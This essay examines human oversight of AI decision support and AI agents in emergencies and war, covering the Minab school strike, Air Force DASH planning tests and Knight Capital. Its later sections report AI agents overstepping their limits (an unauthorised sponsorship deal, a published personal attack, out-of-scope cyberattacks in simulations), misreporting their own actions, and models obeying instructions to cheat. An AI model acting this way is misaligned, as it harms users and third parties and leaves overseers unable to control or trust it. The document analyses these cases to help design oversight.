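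When time is short, a designer applying the theory has to compare the time a check takes with the time that remains, as well as with the time the user would need alone. Suppose the commander would need 40 minutes to work out the best route unaided but has only 18. An explanation that takes 5 minutes to check fits into that time and adds a safeguard. One that takes 30 minutes is useless that night, even though checking it is faster than working out the route. The US medical regulator has a similar concern about time-critical software, because its users may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

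Even when checking exposes a bad recommendation, it often doesn't provide a good one. A path that crosses a wall is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. If the officer reports that the bridge is blocked, the commander knows that River Road is a bad choice, but still doesn't know whether Ridge Road is safe. A commander who discovers the error in minute 17 has one minute to choose an alternative.

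Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the AI could instead advise people on what to check. For each missing piece of information, the system could estimate how likely it is to change the recommendation, how long it will take to get, and how the patient may change in the meantime. A doctor could then decide whether to wait for a brain scan before calling the surgeons. In the wildfire, suppose a call to the bridge takes one minute and would reverse the choice one time in five, while a drone flight over Ridge Road takes twelve minutes and would reverse it one time in fifty. The commander should make the call and probably skip the flight. These estimates could also be wrong, and they would come from the same software as the recommendation.

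### Evidence for and against each option

Miller proposes that decision-support systems should stop making recommendations in some situations. He imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that current systems resemble Bluster, including most that explain themselves, because their explanations justify the machine's choice. An explanation of why River Road is better than Ridge Road gives little help to a commander who wants to know the best case for sheltering in the school.

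In Miller's alternative, which he calls *evaluative AI*, people propose options and the system supplies evidence for and against each. It may help narrow the list but doesn't recommend an option, so people have no recommendation to accept blindly. Miller also thinks this suits the way experts reason. They use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for reasons why these might fail, so a tool that helps them test their ideas builds on their experience. If the tool gave them an answer instead, they might fixate on it.

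There is little evidence for this approach in emergencies. Miller polled more than 100 people at a talk and all but three preferred Prudence, but they were choosing between imaginary friends. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions in which people have time to explore their options. The trauma experiment found no significant benefit from a display without recommendations, compared with no AI. The display summarised the patient's condition but did not set out a case for and against each treatment, so the experiment did not test Miller's proposal. The result is still a reason for caution, because information alone may not challenge a person who already has an answer.

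A reduced version might still fit into a short interval. People in an emergency usually have a first idea within seconds, so the system could wait for it and then show only the strongest piece of evidence against it. The commander who leans towards River Road would see "campsite full, caravans likely at the bridge", and could read that in seconds and check it by phone. But software with incomplete information could present a weak objection as the strongest one and wrongly reassure the commander. Nobody appears to have tested this version under time pressure.

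### Maven and the school in Minab

In war, the number of recommendations can be far larger than in a hospital. Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir for the US military, combines data from many sources and helps staff plan attacks. Its core functions are generating targets, matching them with munitions and assessing the damage after a strike (Defense One, 2026). It finds targets by comparing public information with classified records, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. It can condense hours or days of planning into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

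The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using AI tools in the war on Iran and stressed that humans always make the final decision on targets. In terms of the four functions, Maven does much of the acquisition and analysis and helps draw up the options, while officially a person approves the selection.

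The war began on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They also hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults, while other accounts say about 120 children died. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes the strike as the deadliest reported in the war.

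There is little serious dispute that the United States fired. President Trump initially blamed Iran without giving evidence, ProPublica reports, but within two weeks a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault. Officials and others familiar with the case told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the cause was probably an intelligence error. The military had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Semafor reports that public information showed a school there, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

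The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one American analyst had noticed the school and recorded it in a note in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the target database. This resembles Hill's qualification attrition, except that the information never reached the record people used to choose targets, rather than dropping out of a summary.

The dispute is over how much the AI contributed to the strike. Semafor's sources blame human analysts. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* covers a New York Times report in which officials considered AI an unlikely cause. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude apparently was not decisive in choosing the target, contrary to early reports.

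Later reporting put more weight on how people used Maven. In September 2026, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review. A French summary of Bloomberg's report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, lists faulty intelligence, obsolete images and excessive use of Maven as contributing factors. Its headline calls the AI the origin of the strike, which goes further than the findings in the summary. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

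These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Maven may have processed an out-of-date record as its designers intended, and people may have relied too much on the result. In that case, "human error" and "over-reliance on AI" describe the same event. Dnevni avaz's *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026) reports a more serious allegation, that senior officers knowingly bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was outdated. It also points to haste and to cuts in the team responsible for protecting civilians. If the officers did bypass the warnings, the system had given them a reason to doubt the target, and the failure lay in how they responded.

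*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could catch an old photograph or a missing update, but it will not help if the second review draws on the same disconnected databases as the first.

### What a strike rate shows

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this is a rate of output and does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. If 100 people reviewed targets in parallel around the clock, each target could have received 2.4 hours of one person's attention. Staff could also have prepared the list weeks or years earlier. Conversely, a force that strikes ten targets a day may glance at each for only a few seconds. Judging the quality of review requires knowing how many people reviewed the targets,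 when they did so, what they looked at and how often they rejected one.

A proper review that took an hour per target would require 1,000 hours of staff time for the first day's targets alone. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day. If software proposes many more targets and the number of reviewers stays the same or falls, reviewers have less time for each target. The reported cuts to civilian protection are therefore relevant even if nobody can show that they caused this particular mistake.

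In Gaza, Israeli intelligence staff at times spent 20 seconds verifying a target produced by a system called Lavender, according to The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026). Keating cites reporting by the magazine +972 that Lavender was wrong in as many as 10% of cases, and that staff often served as a "rubber stamp". At that rate, 1,000 approvals would include up to 100 mistakes if reviewers caught none of them, and 20 seconds leaves little time to consult anything beyond the screen. No comparable figure for review times in Iran has become public.

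Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated after the strike. These figures are old, and they measure object recognition in images. In Minab, the building was where the database placed it, and the error was about what it had become. A perfect object detector could have made the same mistake if nobody had used it to compare old pictures with new ones.

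More time would not necessarily have helped either. A reviewer with three hours and the same outdated file might have approved the strike with greater confidence. A current satellite image or an ordinary online map would have given a reviewer a chance to notice the school, even in five minutes. Fok and Weld's point applies here too. A list of the intelligence behind a target explains the recommendation, but reviewers can verify it only with a source that doesn't share the file's errors.

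It is also doubtful that the decision was very time-critical. Unlike a moving missile launcher, which may be gone in ten minutes, a building stays where it is. Commanders may have had military reasons for hitting many sites at once on the first day, before Iran could respond. But that time pressure came from the plan, not the target, and whoever sets a plan's pace also determines how much time is left to check it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

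### A false report about a Chinese ship

Another incident from the same war shows how an error can spread without a targeting system. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst who had used AI had misidentified the cargo. Keating, who recounts the report, writes that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources thought the incident "almost started a war".

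Keating calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias, though he notes that CNN did not report how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. The analyst might have trusted a false summary, asked a badly worded question or ignored a caveat. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts have always failed to pass on the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

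Unlike in the Minab case, someone caught the error in time. Boarding a ship takes hours of preparation, and every stage gives people a chance to ask how they know what is on board. By the time the planes took off, however, the people preparing the operation had a finished intelligence report, and probably had less reason to suspect it than if they had seen the AI's output themselves. To learn how to prevent another such report, investigators would have to find out what prompted someone to look again.

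### Who has answered for Minab

The American public has not yet received a full official explanation of the school strike. The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March 2026 and interviewed service members who had taken part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Central Command received the findings in April. An official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the delay since then was because the failures went back years and involved several layers, so investigators needed to look further. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It had still not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

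None of this coverage names an officer, analyst or contractor who has faced discipline or charges. "There's zero accountability," Wes Bryant, a critic of the Pentagon's conduct, told ProPublica early in the war. The official's explanation for the delay also suggests why blame may be hard to assign. One person may have left the site's record unchanged for years, another may have built the tool that kept the 2019 note separate, and a third may have approved the strike based on what the screen showed. If the inquiry holds only the third person responsible, that person could become what researchers call a *moral crumple zone*, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

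Congress has not seen the findings, so it cannot question them. Air Force Times reported in March that House Democrats had asked whether a human verified the target in Minab. If the answer is yes, they would still have to ask what that person looked at and for how long.

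## Can the recommended action be carried out?

A commander can check a recommendation, find nothing wrong with it and still give an order that nobody can carry out. Suppose River Road is open and the bridge is clear. The software's plan moves the 40 care-home residents in seven minibuses with six places each, but two of the minibuses are in a garage in the next town. The plan fails on *feasibility*, which is whether the crews can carry it out with the people, equipment, information and time they have.

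A plan that is feasible when the software produces it can also be too late by the time the crews receive it. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues define the *Last Time To Decide* for electricity grids as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. In the wildfire, it is minute 20.

Dividing the roles takes up some of those 20 minutes, because someone has to review the plan and then explain it to the crews. If the briefing takes six minutes, the commander has at most 14 for review, even if the plan appears instantly. Faster planning can determine whether the staff meets the limit, although it doesn't shorten the briefing or the evacuation. A staff that needed 16 minutes to write a plan by hand and six to brief it would miss the limit by two minutes, even with no review.

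### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tried to measure how much planning time software can save. In 2025 it ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which programmers built tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In the first experiment, American and Canadian personnel worked through one combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The Air Force reported that decisions came seven times as fast with AI and that machine errors were on par with human error, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Since the run with AI came second, practice may explain some of the gain.

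In July 2025, DASH 2 covered the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools, and the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the software. The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people.

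Reports of the software's speed differ. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that leads the experiments, said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. That is 400 times the rate, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, called the recommendations 16 times faster. An airman who took part said the unaided process lasted about ten minutes. The three may have been describing different measurements, but the public accounts do not reconcile their figures.

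Claude also said that some of the machines' plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Such an error is hard to see because the weapon, aircraft and target may all be ones that would be right in clear weather. His remarks don't contradict the claim that the software was as accurate as people, since people also write plans that don't work.

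DASH 3, in September 2025, set a harder task. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce whole courses of action for problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's January 2026 account by Henley, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97% of the best machine's options met the same standard.

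According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. It also organised the test and hopes to use such software. Its public accounts omit the criteria, the number of plans, and whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. Nobody flew the missions, so "viable" means that a plan looked workable to the people who assessed it.

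The Air Force has also not published the other tools' scores, and the best score in a group is partly luck. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce workable plans 90% of the time, and judges assess 30 plans from each. The top scorer will reach about 97% on average. Such luck is too small to explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but a commander who receives an average tool should expect less than the winner's score. The winning company had also converted the briefing's spreadsheets and narratives into a form its software could use. In a real emergency, somebody would have to do that work before the software could generate plans.

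The test conditions help explain the human score. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them an hour. Participants had about 20 pages of documents to learn, and worked with unclassified imitations of their usual systems and data. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The software received the same briefing and retained all of it. DASH 3 is therefore decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can outplan people on problems they have not trained for, but weak evidence about how the two compare on problems people have trained for.

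It is also weak evidence about the fault that Claude described. Because of limits in the simulation, people added the weather by hand, using cards that announced events such as an airfield closure. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", a good base that people still had to finish. According to Ohlund, none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, only 67% of plans would have no errors.

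Later experiments have come closer to real conditions. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools: one identified possible targets, another matched weapons to them and a third generated courses of action. The Air Force was still analyzing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another DASH whose scenario included logistics and rules of engagement that changed during play. Both affect whether a force can carry out a plan, but Henley gives no viability figures.

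### Three hundred options for each problem

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a battle manager would need 50 minutes to review the solutions to one problem, about three times as long as people took to write three plans of their own. The hour allowed an average of three minutes per problem, enough to look at 18 of the 300 solutions. Reviewing all 6,000 would have taken one person almost 17 hours.

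A commander needs only one good plan, so nobody has to read all 300. One company's tool in DASH 2 gave valid recommendations about 70% of the time. If its errors were scattered at random, someone who went through its list in random order and could recognise a valid plan would usually find one at the first or second attempt. But Ohlund said that a single fix to the tool's algorithm would have raised its validity to more than 90%, so one flaw must have caused at least two thirds of its bad recommendations. A planner that lacks cloud data, for example, may put infrared weapons at the top of the list for every target under the cloud, and someone reading further down would then find the same mistake many times.

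The practical remedy is to rank the options. The DASH 2 tools ranked them by the commander's intent and the changing situation, and often gave reasons, DefenseScoop reports. But if a battle manager reads only the top five of 300 options, the software has made most of the choice by filtering out the other 295.

Much then depends on how somebody turned the commander's intent into a score. In the wildfire, an obvious score is the average time residents take to reach safety. The 40 people in the care home are less than 5% of the town, so they hardly affect the average, and a plan that reaches them last could easily rank first. The commander would see an efficient evacuation at the top of the screen and no sign that whoever chose the score had already made the hardest decision, which was how much priority to give the care home.

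A more cautious filter would remove only the options that the crews cannot carry out, then show the commander a few that differ from each other. Five versions of River Road with different departure times count as one option. The screen should also give the reason for each removal, because a reason such as "too few minibuses" may no longer be true. At a conference, Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's battle-management programmes, suggested limiting AI to narrow uses at first, so that people still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Narrow uses would also help with a list of 300, because someone who expects a certain kind of answer can quickly dismiss a strange one, although they may dismiss a good idea too.

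Faster planning allows more checking only if people use the time saved to check. After the experiment in May 2026, Captain Adam Sochia said that one task had previously taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that the tool let them finish five or six. If that was in the same time, each task took roughly ten minutes. The team used the time saved to do more work, which may be right in a battle, but it left less time for each decision than before.

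### How workable plans turn out not to work

A plan can look sound even when there aren't enough resources to carry it out. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked for a plan from Donovan, a military AI system running on the language model GPT-4o. The plan ignored resource limits, but it looked valid, and the team built on it. They noticed the flaw 30 minutes into play, and even then one member defended the plan because the machine had approved it. Wilcox and Metcalf believe the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They call their evidence anecdotal, and it concerns one team and a model that is now old. But newer models will make the same mistake if nobody tells them what resources are available, and in the wildfire the whole decision has to be made in less than 30 minutes.

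Lists of resources also go out of date. The article by Mussi and colleagues comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for the control rooms of electricity grids, railways and air traffic. Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by switching equipment so the current takes another path, but some equipment has to wait between switching operations. A recommendation to switch it is useful only if the software has a record of when someone last switched it. A tool with ten-minute-old data could recommend an action that was available when it began calculating but no longer is.

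Mussi and colleagues describe railway dispatchers who compare an AI's new timetable with information that nobody has entered into the system. A dispatcher might know, for example, that a driver is about to reach the legal limit on working hours. Correcting the timetable is hard because a change to one train can delay others across the network, so a dispatcher who fixes one impossible detail may have to redo the rest.

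Staffing causes a similar problem in air traffic control. When a sector of airspace becomes too busy, a supervisor can split it so that each controller handles fewer aircraft. Software can detect from the traffic that a split would help, but the new sector needs a controller, and the only spare one may have just gone home ill. A recommended action may also be outside the decision-maker's authority. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order action in space or cyberspace. A plan that includes such action has to wait for another commander's approval, and a planner that treats the approval as instant will set the deadline for deciding too late.

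Some plans are feasible in every detail but too intricate to explain. One of the DASH 2 battle managers told DefenseScoop that a single strike may need different weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. Software can coordinate many such pieces to the second, but every crew has to learn its part. Using 30 separate departure times might in theory shorten an evacuation by four minutes but add ten minutes to the briefing.

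*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains that British air traffic controllers are trained to give instructions that will keep aircraft safely apart even if no further instruction follows. A missed radio call then causes delay instead of danger. A plan that is safe only if every later turn comes on time is more likely to fail, however good its average result. Carvell and colleagues adapted the exercises used to train human controllers so that instructors can grade AI agents on them, which brings the tests closer to real work than most academic simulations. However, the agents send their instructions through a software connection, so the exercises don't test giving instructions to pilots by radio. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), which describes the simulator used in these tests, acknowledges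 that numerical scores do not fully capture whether an agent's intentions are appropriate, so controllers can also inspect its planned manoeuvres and comment on them.

AI4REALNET has not yet shown how often plans fail in these ways. Its account of the problems draws on a workshop with grid, railway and air traffic organisations. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that by September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust, but includes no results from operators.

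### What the remedies cost in minutes

One remedy is to give the planner *hard constraints*, rules that no plan may break, such as never assigning more passengers than there are seats. Most of the work comes before the emergency, and a simple rule takes almost no time to check during it. Other checks take longer. Bessa (2026) notes in *AINETUS*, a set of slides on the AI4REALNET project's software, that the physics-based tools in today's control rooms are robust but can be too slow for real-time action. The project is developing a neural network that estimates power flows faster while respecting physical laws, and another tool that predicts when an AI agent will fail. Constraints also depend on accurate data. If the list shows seven minibuses but fewer are available, the seat rule will still pass a plan that uses seven.

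The people who will carry out the plan can catch that error. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, air traffic controllers can accept, override or adjust an AI's recommendation, or ask pilots, supervisors or ground staff to verify it. Researchers do not seem to have timed such checks, but how long one takes depends on how the commander organises it. Telephoning five crew leaders for two minutes each takes ten minutes, half the time available for the decision. A single radio call to all five might take three, and the commander can keep reviewing the plan while they check. A crew leader is more likely to count the minibuses if asked "Can you load 40 people into seven minibuses?" than if asked "Any problems?" Asking about two plans in the same call takes slightly longer but gives the commander an alternative that the crews have also checked.

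This kind of check covers only what the commander thinks to ask, and only at that moment, so crews also need the right to refuse an order they cannot carry out. An early refusal leaves more time for another plan, with 14 minutes left at minute six but only one at minute 19. After minute 20, a full evacuation can no longer finish in time, so stopping may be as dangerous as going on. A refusal that includes a figure, such as "five minibuses, 30 places", is more useful than a bare "no". The software can use that figure to produce a new plan in seconds, while a human staff might need another quarter of an hour. This may be the best use of a very fast planner, since refusals then lose much less time, although someone still has to review and brief the new plan.

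If organisations give people no way to refuse a recommended action, people will find their own. The War Zone describes tests by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. A crew leader who quietly ignores the software also prevents it from helping, and leaves the commander believing that the plan is under way. An agreed procedure for refusing at least brings the objection to someone who can change the plan. Rules agreed beforehand should settle who prevails if the commander or the software still disagrees.

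Rehearsal lets crews do the most time-consuming work before an emergency. Grid operators already plan some actions in advance, either because they can foresee the problem or because the action takes long to prepare, and leave fast actions until they are needed. If the town's crews practised three evacuations every spring, the commander could brief River Road in one minute instead of six. The software would choose among the plans the crews had practised and adjust the details.

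A rehearsed list is limited to what somebody thought of earlier, while one attraction of AI planners is that they suggest things nobody thought of. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, valued the tools for proposing satellites and ships where a battle manager would have picked an aircraft by habit. But Mucheberger also admitted to lacking the training to make full use of the other services' systems. A town could get some new ideas and still rehearse them by running the planner in winter, picking out the suggestions that surprise the crews, and using a quiet Sunday to time how long it takes to load the minibuses.

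## What happens when people choose and AI agents act?

Once the commander has chosen a plan that the crews can carry out, AI agents could do much of the work. An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools, without a person approving each step. In the wildfire, agents that run the traffic lights, phone alerts and minibus dispatch might give the commander ten more minutes to choose. The commander would formally keep the strategic role, but how much of it they keep in practice depends on what the agents do between receiving the order and acting on it.

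### From an order to an action

In the usual sequence, as Yao (2026) describes it in *Acting with AI*, a person gives an instruction and the agent breaks it into subgoals. The agent picks a tool for each subgoal, such as a web search, a message or a payment, then evaluates the result and revises the subgoals if necessary. Some designs divide the work among several agents. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for Brazil's armed forces in which a coordinating agent splits a request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, each of which can use only the tools and data its job requires.

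Suppose the commander orders the town to evacuate by River Road. The coordinating agent sets four subgoals: warn the residents, clear the route, load the care home's minibuses and keep traffic moving over the bridge. Twelve minutes later, a queue is growing at the bridge. Fewer cars on River Road would shorten it, so the agent changes the signs on two streets and sends 150 people up Ridge Road. Each step is a reasonable way to achieve the one before it, but these people are now driving through dry forest on a road the commander had rejected, and no person decided to send them there.

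The agent can also end up making a choice for the commander before anything goes wrong. The evacuation order doesn't specify who leaves first, so the agent has to pick a sequence. If it starts with the streets that empty fastest, the care home goes last. Long tasks leave more room for such choices. Braga and colleagues cite research showing that agents built on language models do markedly worse as the chain of dependent steps grows, partly because errors accumulate and earlier information drops out. In the wildfire, the agent might lose the commander's reason for avoiding Ridge Road.

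### A sponsorship in Davos

Yao retells a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

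In Yao's description of this arrangement, the person controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". The sponsorship was a way of getting Heyneman to Davos, so on that description it belonged to the "how". Yao therefore treats it as an unauthorised means to an authorised end, which affects the tort rules that would apply. But a course of action specifies resources as well as an aim. Heyneman had chosen to ask for a slot, and the agent replaced asking with buying. Anyone shown both options would have had to choose between them. The agent made a strategic choice while carrying out an operational task, much like the bus driver in the chlorine leak who turns back, although the driver would have known that the plan had changed.

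Such a choice doesn't always involve money. Yao recounts a software maintainer's February 2026 report about an agent that its operator had set up to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and blog. After the maintainer's project rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. The operator reportedly had not read the post beforehand. A spending limit would not have flagged the post, because publishing it cost nothing.

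Yao suggests looking for steps that are irreversible, affect third parties, have legal consequences or fall outside the user's ordinary environment. Sending 150 people up Ridge Road meets at least two of these conditions. The two incidents show how an agent can take over a choice, but not how often this happens.

### Broad goals and false reports

The person giving the order can also leave a choice open, sometimes because avoiding it is convenient. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the form of an instruction affects honesty. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. They would earn 35 cents by reporting the rolls honestly and 60 cents by reporting ten sixes.

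One group reported the rolls themselves, while the other three delegated the reports to a simple program. Of these three, one group wrote an explicit rule for each number on the die. Another chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who delegated using explicit rules, 50% using example data and only 15% using the dial. In a second study of 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar.

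The 15% figure should be read with caution because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the numbers that participants reported, which avoids the strict cut-off, but a careless middle setting would inflate those numbers too. However, people who used the dial or the example data were also more likely to cheat fully, which is harder to explain by carelessness. Whether users were careless or dishonest, the program produced false reports that they never had to state explicitly.

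Delegating to a machine did not have the same effect when people gave instructions in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote such instructions for human and AI agents. They classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

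In this dice task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. AI models obeyed about 95% of them in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Human crews also sometimes refuse an order they think is wrong, and a town that replaces them with AI agents may lose that check.

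Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. In the dice task, three of the four models still mostly cheated after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The most effective warning was a flat prohibition on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions.

A commander's order to "get everyone out as fast as possible" is like turning the dial all the way to speed. It doesn't specify what should happen to the 40 people who take longest to move. A better order would be to use River Road only, load the care home first and never send residents up Ridge Road without asking. This order takes perhaps 20 seconds longer to give, and the commander has to settle the conflict between speed and the care home before giving it. The commander shouldn't specify every movement, because agents need some freedom to deal with problems such as a stalled car. The experiments involved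 a few cents and no emergency, so they support this advice only by analogy.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A clear order offers little protection if the software that carries it out is faulty. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. The software followed fixed rules, unlike a modern AI agent, but the case is still useful because the US Securities and Exchange Commission later reconstructed it in detail.

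A technician had installed Knight's new code on only seven of its eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the switch started the old function. This function split each customer's order into smaller ones and should have stopped once the order was filled. But Knight had moved the code that kept count, so the function kept sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades.

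Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

The losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so Knight would have lost about $50 million while someone spent five minutes working out the problem. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions worth more than $6 billion. If those positions had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit in about one second.

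Cars move more slowly than share orders, but phone alerts go out just as fast, so an agent could direct 900 people to the wrong road before anyone at the command post had finished reading the message.

### Do current agents stay within their task?

Knight's software could only follow its rules, but current agents choose their own steps, so they can also go beyond the task. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for this reason in September 2026. It had planned to release the model in October, and the model was expected in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

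Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal. First, it would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe, a problem OpenAI calls "scope authorization". Second, it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done.

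These two faults make each other worse because a supervisor often has only the agent's own report to rely on. An agent that exceeds its task and misreports its actions can therefore be hard to catch. The model was also better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help, so an agent can become more capable and also more likely to exceed its task.

There is similar evidence about the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the model was told only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. It attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two previous OpenAI models did. The Institute simulated every action and switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what customers would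 experience.

None of this shows how often an agent would redirect residents during a fire. OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can find the fault before release. But a town can't infer from an agent's general ability that the agent will keep to River Road. The town would have to test the agent in simulated evacuations, including some in which the bridge jams and Ridge Road looks faster.

### Safeguards and the time they take

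A safeguard can either make a step impossible or instruct the agent not to take it. An instruction works only if the agent obeys, and developers don't assume it will. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests of whether the model respects warnings and automatic review. In the wildfire, having the traffic-signal system reject any command that opens Ridge Road would be safer than instructing the agent not to open it.

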